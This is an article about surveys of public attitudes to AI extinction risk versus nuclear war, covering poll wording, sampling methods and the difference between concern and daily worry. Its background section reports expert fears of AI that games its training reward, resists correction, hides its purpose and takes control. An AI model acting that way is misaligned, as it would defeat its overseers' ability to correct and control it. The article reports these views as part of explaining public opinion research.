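# Concern without anxiety: how the public regards AI risk and weighs it against nuclear war

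## The two dangers and how surveys ask about them

Research on public attitudes to AI risk covers what people outside the AI field believe, feel and do about the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale. Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys, mostly conducted in North America and Europe. Pollsters often ask about AI alongside nuclear war, a danger that people have lived with since 1945 and that psychologists studied closely during the Cold War.

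*Extinction risk* is the chance that some cause kills all or nearly all human beings. *Existential risk* is broader and also includes the permanent collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human control over the future. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the scholarship, makes a similar distinction and adds a looser term, *global catastrophic risk*, for events that would do serious damage worldwide whether or not anyone survived them.

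### What researchers fear from AI and from nuclear war

The argument about AI starts from the leading companies' aim of building systems that outperform people at nearly everything. Such a system would not automatically share people's goals. Developers train models by rewarding answers that score well, and a model may learn to maximize the score instead of serving the purpose behind it. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made this point to an audience in Toronto in November 2026. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, because correction would interfere with that goal, and it could harm people without being hostile to them. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that a small error might lead such a system to "reallocate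 towards its own goals the resources we need to survive".

People could also lose control of AI and survive. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, spoke at the same Toronto lectures. He described a takeover as AI systems running the world when nobody, not even a president, could stop them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano putting the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano thought many deaths were reasonably likely, but regarded a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody died. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the slower possibility that AI systems accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence until people are no longer in control.

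Many experts don't believe any of this will happen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a severe loss of control would require three conditions at once: AI systems able to undermine human control, a tendency in those systems to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Sceptics doubt that AI systems will ever have that ability, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on how experts think of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they can't.

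Michael Vermeer is a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer's team asked whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do so. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer concluded that it would be very hard, though not impossible. The AI would have to make human extinction its objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and then keep running without people to maintain it. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that an AI already in control would have unlimited time. That is a fair point about what happens after a takeover, but it doesn't address how hard the takeover would be.

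The danger from nuclear war requires less speculation about motives. Blast, fire and fallout would kill enormous numbers of people directly, but the larger fear is that burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. According to *Public health and nuclear winter*, the smoke would stay aloft for years, spread around the globe, block sunlight and cool the ground below. Harvests would then fail even in countries that had not been bombed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one modelling team's estimate that more than 2 billion people could die from a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between Russia and the United States. Another team expects far less soot to rise and the effects to be milder.

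Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces that dispute to the early 1980s and finds that scientists have largely split by employer. University and civilian scientists tend to predict severe cooling, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross sympathizes with the first group. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that Congress ordered, a National Academies committee found the greatest uncertainty in how the fires would behave and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Even the grim estimates predict survivors. Vermeer's team judged that launching every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 of them, would probably not kill everyone, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also think direct extinction unlikely.

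Nuclear war has a known mechanism and could wreck civilisation, but it probably would not end the species. The case for extinction by AI is more direct, but it depends on machines and behaviour that experts still argue about. A respondent could therefore sensibly name nuclear war when asked about "the greater threat" and AI when asked about "human extinction".

### The statement of May 2023

Many of the surveys that compare the two dangers borrow their wording from the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that priority alongside other "societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger claims to have initiated the statement.

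More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by that day, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The third laureate, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed, and neither had Meta's leaders. Some signatories also knew about nuclear risk, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief.

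Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that the text was short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign it. The brevity makes answers harder to interpret when a poll later uses the sentence. "Alongside" does not mean "as likely as" or "as bad as", so a person can agree with the statement and still think nuclear war is a much greater danger. The sentence also contains no policy. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement and put the risk "on scale with nuclear war".

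Some signatories of the warning have since estimated the risk. In September 2026, Hinton called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

### One respondent, many answers

Imagine that a polling firm sends a questionnaire to Denise, a school bus dispatcher. It begins with an *open question*, which people answer in their own words: "What is the most important problem facing the country?" Denise types "rent and groceries". She doesn't think of AI, so its *salience* for her (how readily it comes to mind without prompting) is low.

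The next question is a *closed question*, which offers a list of answers. Denise has to rank ten problems by how much they matter to her vote, and she puts AI seventh. That ranking is her *issue priority*, which means where she places an issue among the problems that matter most to her vote or to government.

Then the firm asks how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and she writes 5%. This is *perceived likelihood*, meaning how probable a person says an event is, in words or as a number. The firm also asks how concerned she is about this outcome, and she ticks "very concerned". *Concern* here means a judgement, given when asked, that something is a serious matter, whether or not the person feels anything about it.

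Denise hardly ever worries about it. *Worry* means repeated uneasy thoughts about something in ordinary life, and on an ordinary day she thinks about late buses. *Anxiety* means a lasting state of tension or dread, strong enough to register on a psychological scale or to disturb daily life. Denise scores near the bottom of such a scale.

The last page is about *safety measures*, rules or actions meant to reduce danger from AI, such as safety standards, a slowdown or a pause. Denise strongly supports compulsory testing of new systems. She has never written to a politician about it or given money to a campaign, and she doubts that either would do any good. She has a weak sense of *efficacy*, the belief that one's own or collective action can change the outcome.

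Denise's answers are consistent, though a careless headline could use one of them to portray her as alarmed or another to portray her as indifferent. A five per cent chance, or one in twenty, that everybody dies is a serious matter, so she can think it unlikely and still be very concerned. She makes that judgement in a few seconds when someone asks for it. To worry, she would have to keep thinking about it, and nothing in her week reminds her of it. Her ranking doesn't conflict with her concern either, because she can call all ten problems very serious but can put only one of them first. Supporting a test requirement takes her one click, while campaigning for one would take evenings that she expects would be wasted.

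The reverse can also happen. Denise's neighbour might lie awake over AI while putting the chance of extinction at 1%. An answer on one of these scales is therefore poor evidence about another, so we cannot treat a poll of concern as a measure of fear.

Attitude researchers have long used a coarser version of this distinction. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) separates what people think from how they feel and how they act, much as the psychologist Susan Fiske did for nuclear war in the 1980s. Its database contains about 1,800 survey questions on AI from studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, and the vast majority of the public opinion questions in it were about what people think. There is therefore much more evidence on what people think than on how they feel or act.

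### From answers to percentages

The order of questions can affect the answers. If the firm had asked Denise about extinction first, she might well have mentioned AI when asked about the country's most important problem. Pollsters guard against this by asking open questions early, or by varying the order so that any effect of position averages out. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled Americans about the CAIS statement in June 2023, asked each person both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it. It randomised which question came first and whether the favourable answers were at the top or the bottom of the list.

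Closed questions distort answers too, because the list reminds people of problems they would not have thought of and excludes any answer that isn't on it. Open questions avoid both faults but miss people who care about an issue and happened to think of another one first.

Surveys also differ in how they recruit respondents. In a *probability sample*, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. An *opt-in panel* is made up of people who have volunteered to take surveys, usually for small payments. Panels are fast and cheap, but nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in one, and people who regularly answer online questionnaires may see AI differently from other people.

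The *margin of error* describes how far a random sample is likely to miss the true figure by luck alone. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With 1,000 respondents and a share of 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many respondents. The margin on a change between two such polls is larger, about 4.4 points, so a shift of 3 points from one year to the next may be due to chance. The formula covers only chance variation from random sampling, not errors from bad wording or from people refusing to take part. Opt-in panels aren't drawn at random, so the formula applies to them only if one assumes that the adjusted sample behaves like a random one.

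*Weighting* is the simplest adjustment. Suppose 60% of a sample have degrees, compared with 40% of the population. The pollster counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a half. If 30% of the graduates and 50% of the others say yes to a question, the raw result is 38% and the weighted result is 42%. Weighting in this way makes the result less precise, so 1,000 weighted responses provide about as much information as 857 unweighted ones.

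Weighting gets clumsy when the pollster wants to correct for many traits at once. Two sexes, six age bands, five levels of education and the fifty states plus Washington, D.C. already make 3,060 combinations, more than the number of people in most polls. *Multilevel regression and poststratification*, or MRP, deals with this in two steps. First a statistical model estimates how each trait goes with the answer. Where a combination has few respondents or none, the model leans on similar people elsewhere, so that its estimate for women like Denise in Ohio draws on women like her in Michigan and on other Ohioans. In the second step the pollster takes the estimate for each combination, multiplies it by the number of such people in the census, adds up the results and divides by the total population:

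population estimate = Σ( *N*ⱼ × *θ*ⱼ ) / Σ *N*ⱼ

Here *N*ⱼ is the number of people in combination *j*, and *θ*ⱼ is the model's estimate of the share of them who would say yes.

Rethink Priorities used this method in its June 2023 poll. It recruited 2,503 adults through Prolific, an opt-in panel, and kept the 2,407 who consented, answered the questions and passed its attention checks. It then adjusted the results for age, sex, race, income, education, party, state and how each state voted in 2020.

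MRP can correct a sample that has too many graduates or too few Republicans, but it assumes that people who join a panel give the same answers as otherwise identical people who don't. If their answers differ, MRP can't correct for it. Rethink Priorities tested one version of this problem by reweighting its sample according to how often people used the internet, and the estimates barely changed. But around 7% of American adults never went online in 2021, and an online poll has no answers from them to weight.

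## What people mean when they say they are concerned about AI

Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". That total is made up of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

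Two weeks earlier, the London firm Public First had surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico, asking them to rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Respondents were rating a risk, so their answers don't measure how they felt about it. "Almost certain" is also ambiguous. Landymore takes it to mean almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out, which is a weaker belief than being almost certain that it will.

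CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. This worry covers much more than extinction, since a single fatal accident would count.

The press made some of these results sound more emotional than the questions were. The headline on Landymore's article presents a rating of risk as terror, and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) presents the concern Quinnipiac measured as fear. Pollsters do this too. The polling company YouGov used the title *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* for results from a question about concern.

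All three September polls followed a rapid series of public warnings. Landymore writes that a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Public First began its interviews within days.

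It is hard to tell how far the warnings changed people's minds, but unease about AI was widespread before them. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023 and up from 37% in 2021. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, about the same as in March. Concern about human survival could still have risen sharply while these broader judgements stayed the same.

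Later polls were also gloomy, though their main findings weren't about extinction. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Later that month, ABC News published *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). In December, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that more than half of Americans consider AI harmful to humanity and only 13% see a positive effect on society, according to Newpost's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek news report. A person could choose "harmful to humanity" because of lost jobs or fake videos rather than a fear of extinction.

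### YouGov's test of question order

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, "if at all", that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The combined 46% is the best-known earlier figure, and YouGov obtained it twice in one month.

An obvious objection to this result is that respondents had just read an alarming phrase when they reached the extinction question, with no opposing view to balance it. They had already answered two questions, one on how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence and one on whether they would support a pause in some AI development. The pause question quoted an open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

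After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a follow-up poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the question about a pause later in the poll. YouGov began by asking how likely humanity was to end, from any cause, within ten, a hundred, a thousand and a million years, and how concerned people were about it. It brought up AI only after these questions, as one of nine possible causes.

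YouGov also added a screening question about how likely AI was to end the human race, and anyone who answered "impossible" skipped the question about concern. The original poll was worded more or less as if AI could do this. Respondents who found the idea absurd could answer "not at all concerned", but they could not reject the premise.

Ten per cent of the sample said it was impossible. Even so, 18% of all respondents were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, which again totals 46%. Among those who were asked the concern question, the share was about 51%.

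The level of concern was nearly identical after YouGov removed the quoted warning, which is good evidence that the original 46% did not depend on one frightening phrase. Question order could still have an effect, because YouGov changed several things at once. Removing the warning may have lowered concern while the new run of questions about human extinction raised it by a similar amount. A sample of 1,000 is also too small to reveal a slight effect.

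YouGov could have tested this more cleanly by randomly assigning people to one order or the other within a single poll. It used random assignment in the follow-up only to compare wordings of the pause question. Both polls also used the word "concerned", so we can't infer from their agreement what respondents meant by it.

### Has concern risen since 2023?

YouGov (2023) asked the extinction question again that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey that used the same wording. Together with the April polls, these surveys suggest that concern fell for a while.

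| When people answered | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% |

The drop from 43% to 36% is about twice what chance would normally produce between two random samples of this size, but differences between the panels could explain part of it.

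By 2026 concern had risen again, at least on the left. YouGov's update found 61% of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023. The figure for conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The two groups were about equally concerned in 2023 and are now 17 points apart. Public First's question about risk found a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

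The questions behind Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 46% in April 2023 differ too much to show that concern has risen sharply. YouGov asked about AI that *will* cause the *end* of the human race. Quinnipiac asked about AI that *could potentially threaten* human survival, and it is much easier to be concerned about a possible threat than about an actual extinction. A softly worded question had already produced a similar figure in Britain in December 2025, nine months before the September warnings, when YouGov found 75% of adults concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity (29% very concerned and 45% somewhat, with the discrepancy due to rounding).

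British opinion may have shifted since. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings about the technology.

### Why a named cause attracts more concern

Before the follow-up poll of April 2023 mentioned any cause, 43% of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Oddly, more of them (46%) were concerned about AI ending it, and still more were concerned about several other causes, most often nuclear weapons and world war.

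If concern simply tracked probability, this could not happen. Every way in which AI might end the human race is also a way in which the human race might end, so extinction by AI cannot be more probable than extinction from all causes together:

P(extinction by AI) ≤ P(extinction by any cause)

The pattern across all nine causes matters more than the 3-point gap for AI, which is small enough to ignore. 83% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about one or more of the causes, but only 43% had expressed concern about extinction in general. At least 40% of the sample were therefore concerned about a specific cause of extinction but had not said they were concerned about extinction itself.

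YouGov calls this the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. That is surely partly right, because "the end of the human race on Earth" is abstract, while each cause on a list is easy to picture. YouGov's list included an alien invasion, and a quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned even about that.

But the answers are fallacious only if people meant them as probabilities. Someone may accept that humanity will end eventually, perhaps in a million years, without being concerned about it. The same person could, without contradiction, be very concerned about an extinction that a few companies might cause this century and that somebody could prevent.

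A later YouGov survey may show the same effect. In early 2026, YouGov asked about the end of the human race through "a technology", without naming one, and 41% were concerned. Among Republicans, 37% were concerned, compared with the 44% of conservatives who were concerned about AI in particular. AI is a technology, so the broader question should attract at least as much concern. This is only a hint, because the surveys were done at different times and Republicans are not quite the same group as conservatives.

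### One answer, three meanings

The question "How concerned are you about the possibility of X?" can be about how probable X is, how bad X would be, or how X makes a person feel. Three people who tick "somewhat concerned" on the same questionnaire may therefore mean different things.

Marcus, an insurance underwriter, puts the chance that AI will end the human race this century at 10%. He reserves "very concerned" for risks above 25%, so he ticks a milder answer. He bases that answer on his estimate of the probability, and he feels nothing in particular as he gives it.

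Ruth, a retired nurse, thinks AI killing everyone only happens in films. If pressed, she would put the chance at one in a million. But "everyone" includes her grandchildren, and "not at all concerned" seems a heartless answer, so she says she is concerned because of how bad the outcome would be.

When asked whether she is concerned about AI, Jade, who is nineteen, says yes because the question makes her uneasy. She has no view on the odds of harm, and by dinner she has forgotten the question.

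Marcus, Ruth and Jade all give the pollster the same answer. If a panel of scientists they all trust announced that the risk was ten times smaller than anyone had thought, Marcus would drop to "not very concerned". Ruth's answer would stay the same, because she already thought the risk negligible. Jade might feel calmer, or she might feel worse for having heard about the subject again. A frightening film would probably change Jade's answer but not Marcus's. So when a poll shows that concern has gone up, people may have raised their estimates of the risk, begun to take the stakes more seriously, or had an unpleasant week of news.

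These three would all have given the same answer to YouGov's screening question, because none of them thinks extinction by AI is impossible. Asking each of them for a probability would have distinguished Marcus from Ruth, and asking how often they had thought about it in the past week would have shown that none of them thinks about it much.

Some people combine the first two readings, as Denise the bus dispatcher did, by weighing how bad an event would be by how likely it is. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion deaths amounts to eight million deaths on average. This is the most defensible way to use the word "concerned", but pollsters don't tell respondents to use it that way.

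The follow-up poll shows that people don't treat concern and probability as the same thing. Sixty-two per cent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. So at least a fifth of the sample thought this outcome likely but were not concerned about it. Perhaps they welcomed it, or saw no point in being concerned about something nobody can stop.

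People also guess at what a pollster wants to know, and some use the question to express a different opinion. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A person who dislikes those companies may tick "very concerned" about human survival because the survey has no option for expressing that dislike. Nobody knows how common this is, but it would tend to raise the figures for concern.

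The answer scale also matters. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, according to Texas Scorecard, a news site. Around the same time, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to pick from a list any words that described how they felt about advances in AI. Of these, 47% chose "concerned" and 54% chose "cautious". The comparison is rough because the questions and samples differ, but it seems that many people who will accept "somewhat concerned" on a four-point scale would not choose the word "concerned" for themselves.

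A concerned person can also be hopeful. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 37% felt equally concerned and excited. Dreksler and colleagues likewise concluded from their review that many people in America and Britain have both positive and negative feelings about AI, with expectations leaning somewhat towards concern.

### Who is more concerned

In the April 2023 follow-up poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Concern about nuclear weapons and world war did not vary with age, so young adults were not simply more fearful of everything. But the age gap was about as wide for asteroids and alien invasions as for AI, which suggests that part of the age gap on AI had little to do with AI itself.

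Some of the age gap in concern comes from beliefs about likelihood. Thirty per cent of under-30s thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of the oldest group. The gap was wider when YouGov asked about concern over extinction in general, with 62% of under-30s concerned and 29% of the oldest group. Younger people seem to be more concerned than one would expect from their estimates alone.

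Answers to questions about AI in general vary less consistently with age. Texas Scorecard describes the 80% in Quinnipiac's March poll as similar in every age group. Other polls find younger adults more negative. Semafor reports that in a 2026 Gallup survey with Bentley University, nearly half of people aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults. *Poll* (Smith, 2026) describes a March 2026 NBC News poll of registered voters in which people aged 18 to 34 and women under 50 were the most negative groups.

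Knowing someone's sex barely helps predict how concerned they are about AI, although the last result might suggest otherwise. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, measured people's concern about 16 possible problems with AI and tried to predict it from their demographic traits. The traits explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people. Only being a woman and being spiritual had noticeable predictive power, and both effects were small.

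In the follow-up poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the frequent users weren't just more easily alarmed. Age probably explains some of the difference. In YouGov's British survey, 58% of people aged 18 to 24 used AI frequently, compared with 19% of those aged 55 and over, and younger Americans probably used it more than older ones too.

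People who say they know a great deal about AI are also more likely to be concerned about extinction. In late 2024, 49% of them were, 13 points above the average, according to MarketingProfs. General worry about AI no longer seems to depend on how much people use it. In August 2026, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

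### Misuse or machines acting alone

A person concerned about AI and human survival may be thinking of a system that escapes control, or of a terrorist who uses AI to design a disease. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

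Of the 73% of adults who were concerned about human survival, more than half did not put autonomous AI first. Only 33% of all adults did, which leaves at least 40% who were concerned but did not. Many of them may still take runaway AI seriously, since the question made them choose, and the CBS poll found that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own. But most of the public did not rank autonomous AI as their top concern, although it dominates expert argument about extinction.

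In Britain, too, the most commonly named harms involve human wrongdoing or deceit. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics asked adults in Great Britain about AI's negative effects, and 81% mentioned the difficulty of telling whether news or information is fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent, and 63% a greater chance of falling victim to cybercrime.

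## Daily worry and anxiety about AI

In April 2023, YouGov twice found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. That same month, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on their own life and on society more broadly. It estimated that 72% of American adults worried only a little or not at all.

Rethink Priorities thought YouGov's result could suggest to readers that emotional involvement was widespread and active, so it asked about worry and the likelihood of extinction in separate questions. The final sample had 2,444 adults, and the methods were the same as in its June poll on the CAIS statement.

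Rethink Priorities repeated the worry question in that June poll, three days after the statement came out.

| Worry about AI in daily life | April 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% |
| Only a little | 45% | 44% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |
| A lot or more | 7% | 8% |

The second and fourth rows come from subtracting published figures, so they could be a point out.

Daily worry may have risen very slightly between the April and June polls. Rethink Priorities estimated that a randomly chosen American in June would be more worried than one chosen in April 52% of the time, counting ties as half. Two identical groups would give 50%. Respondents had only three days to absorb the statement's warning, and many had probably never heard of it. Still, daily worry barely changed even though the press had been covering AI risk heavily since April.

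These figures are more than three years old, and ChatGPT had been public for less than five months when Rethink Priorities collected the first of them. More recent surveys ask questions that sound similar but measure something else. In the Rutgers survey of August 2026, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, but that doesn't show how often they worried. The phrase "in daily life" in Pew's question refers to where people encounter AI, not how often they worry about it. In 2026 only 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Knight, in *Pew survey*. Pew's figures have been steady since 2023, but daily worry could still have grown.

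Rethink Priorities pointed out that the 2023 polls also had no point of comparison, because it had not asked how much people worried about anything else. If 72% also worry little or not at all about nuclear war, climate change or crime, the result reflects how people live with large problems in general rather than anything specific to AI.

### What goes with worry

Rethink Priorities found that in the April poll, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were a good deal more worried than others. Worry was less strongly linked to expecting AI to cause human extinction within 50 years, and even less strongly to expecting AI to become more intelligent than people.

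Its report gives three possible explanations. Losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction, even for someone who believes both could happen. People may also feel they can do something about a threat to their job, and so keep thinking about it while they work out how to adapt. Or the question about harm and good may cover every complaint a person has about AI, while the extinction question covers only one.

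The third explanation seems the safest. The worry question was about AI's "negative effects" on life and society, so it overlapped heavily with a question about whether AI would do harm. Answers to two broad questions on the same subject usually correlate more closely than answers to a broad one and a narrow one. The poll also can't show whether the worry or the expectation of harm came first, since someone who worries a lot may come to expect harm because of it.

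A later study also fits the catch-all explanation. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a Clearer Thinking survey from October 2025, which asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, shown in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). People who were concerned about one problem tended to be concerned about the others, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Some of that may come from people who choose high numbers on any scale, but much of it looks like a general attitude to AI that affects each answer.

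Misinformation topped the study's list of dangers, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, ranked 13th, ahead of low-quality AI content, relationships with AIs, and the possible suffering of AI systems.

That ranking is only weak evidence that people are unconcerned about superintelligence. Their average answer was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned", and many of the differences in the middle of the list were too small to be reliable. Clearer Thinking's definition also called superintelligence a "hypothetical scenario", a phrase it used for none of the other 15 problems. Half of the sample read longer descriptions with examples, and the one for superintelligence ended by mentioning the possible end of all life on earth. Across all 16 problems, these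 readers rated their concern only 0.14 points higher than people who read a single sentence, a difference that could easily be chance.

Clearer Thinking had first asked people how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Thirty-five percent chose one of the two highest answers for their own lives, and 55% did so for society. While 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

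This probably helps explain the low figures for daily worry. People can think AI is doing serious damage without expecting much of it to reach them. But the online sample was small, and three-quarters of respondents said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole country.

### How many people are concerned but not worried?

No survey has asked the same people both YouGov's question about extinction and Rethink Priorities' question about worry, but we can still work out limits for the size of the group that is concerned without being worried.

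Take 100 Americans in the spring of 2023, of whom 46 are concerned about AI ending the human race and 28 worry about AI at least a fair amount. The overlap is largest if all 28 worriers are also concerned, which leaves 18 people who are concerned but not worried. If none of the worriers are concerned, all 46 concerned people are free of worry. In general, if *C* is the share who are concerned and *W* the share who worry,

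max(0, *C* − *W*) ≤ share concerned but not worried ≤ min(*C*, 1 − *W*)

The upper limit contains 1 − *W* because the group can't be larger than the number of people who don't worry.

For 2023 the answer is therefore between 18% and 46%, probably in the lower part of that range. If concern and worry were unrelated, the figure would be 0.46 × 0.72, or about 33%. But they surely go together to some extent, since people who expected extinction were also more worried in Rethink Priorities' poll, which lowers the figure towards 18%.

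The two percentages come from different surveys with different panels, and that difference matters more than chance. If we treat both panels as random samples, chance could shift the gap between the percentages by about 4 points. But the errors in the two surveys would have to add up to 18 points to close the gap.

The 46% figure covers concern about extinction, while the 28% figure includes people who worry about AI's effect on their jobs or their children's homework. Unless everyone in the 28% had extinction in mind, fewer than 28% worried a fair amount about it. The number of people who were concerned about extinction but did not worry about it was therefore, if anything, larger than the calculation suggests.

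A bigger weakness is that the result depends on where one draws the line.

| Who counts as concerned | Who counts as worried | Concerned but not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat, April 2023: 46% | A fair amount or more, April 2023: 28% | 18–46% |
| Very, April 2023: 19% | A fair amount or more, April 2023: 28% | 0–19% |
| Very or somewhat, April 2023: 46% | Even a little, April 2023: 73% | 0–27% |
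| Very or somewhat, September 2026: 73% | A fair amount or more, April 2023: 28% | 45–72% |
| Very or somewhat, September 2026: 73% | "Worried", August 2026: 50% | 23–50% |

The first row is the fairest summary for 2023, because it would be odd to describe someone who worries "only a little" as anxious about the end of the world. Going by the second row, everyone who was *very* concerned that year may also have worried about AI in daily life. The group that was concerned but not worried could also be empty if even a little worry counts.

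The 73% in the last two rows is the share of Americans who were concerned in the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026. All of them could also be daily worriers only if at least 73% of Americans worried every day, a rise of at least 45 points since April 2023. The Rutgers figure for *W* may overstate daily worry, because people who call themselves worried don't necessarily worry every day. Even with that figure, nearly a quarter of adults are concerned but not worried.

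### The 2026 fear survey

Headlines in October 2026 seemed to contradict this. In *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that people feared AI more than a loved one's terminal diagnosis, and took this as a sign of how much "head space" AI was occupying.

The figures come from the Survey of American Fears, which Chapman University in California has run since 2014. For the 2026 wave, Chapman surveyed 1,221 adults online in April, five months before that autumn's warnings from inside the AI companies. *Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) reproduces the full 2025 questionnaire, which asked "How afraid are you of the following?" and offered four answers: very afraid, afraid, slightly afraid and not afraid. Chapman ranks the fears by the share of people who answer "very afraid" or "afraid".

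The table below compares the ten most common fears of 2026 with the previous year's figures. The 2026 list comes from カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese news report, and the earlier figures come from Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

| Afraid or very afraid of | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% |
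| The US becoming involved in another world war | 55.3% | 58.0% |
| AI harming the political process | not asked | 51.9% |
| People I love becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% |
| People I love dying | 55.3% | 50.6% |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| AI hurting the economy | not asked | 49.7% |
| Government tracking of personal data | 52.7% | 48.9% |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% | 48.2% |
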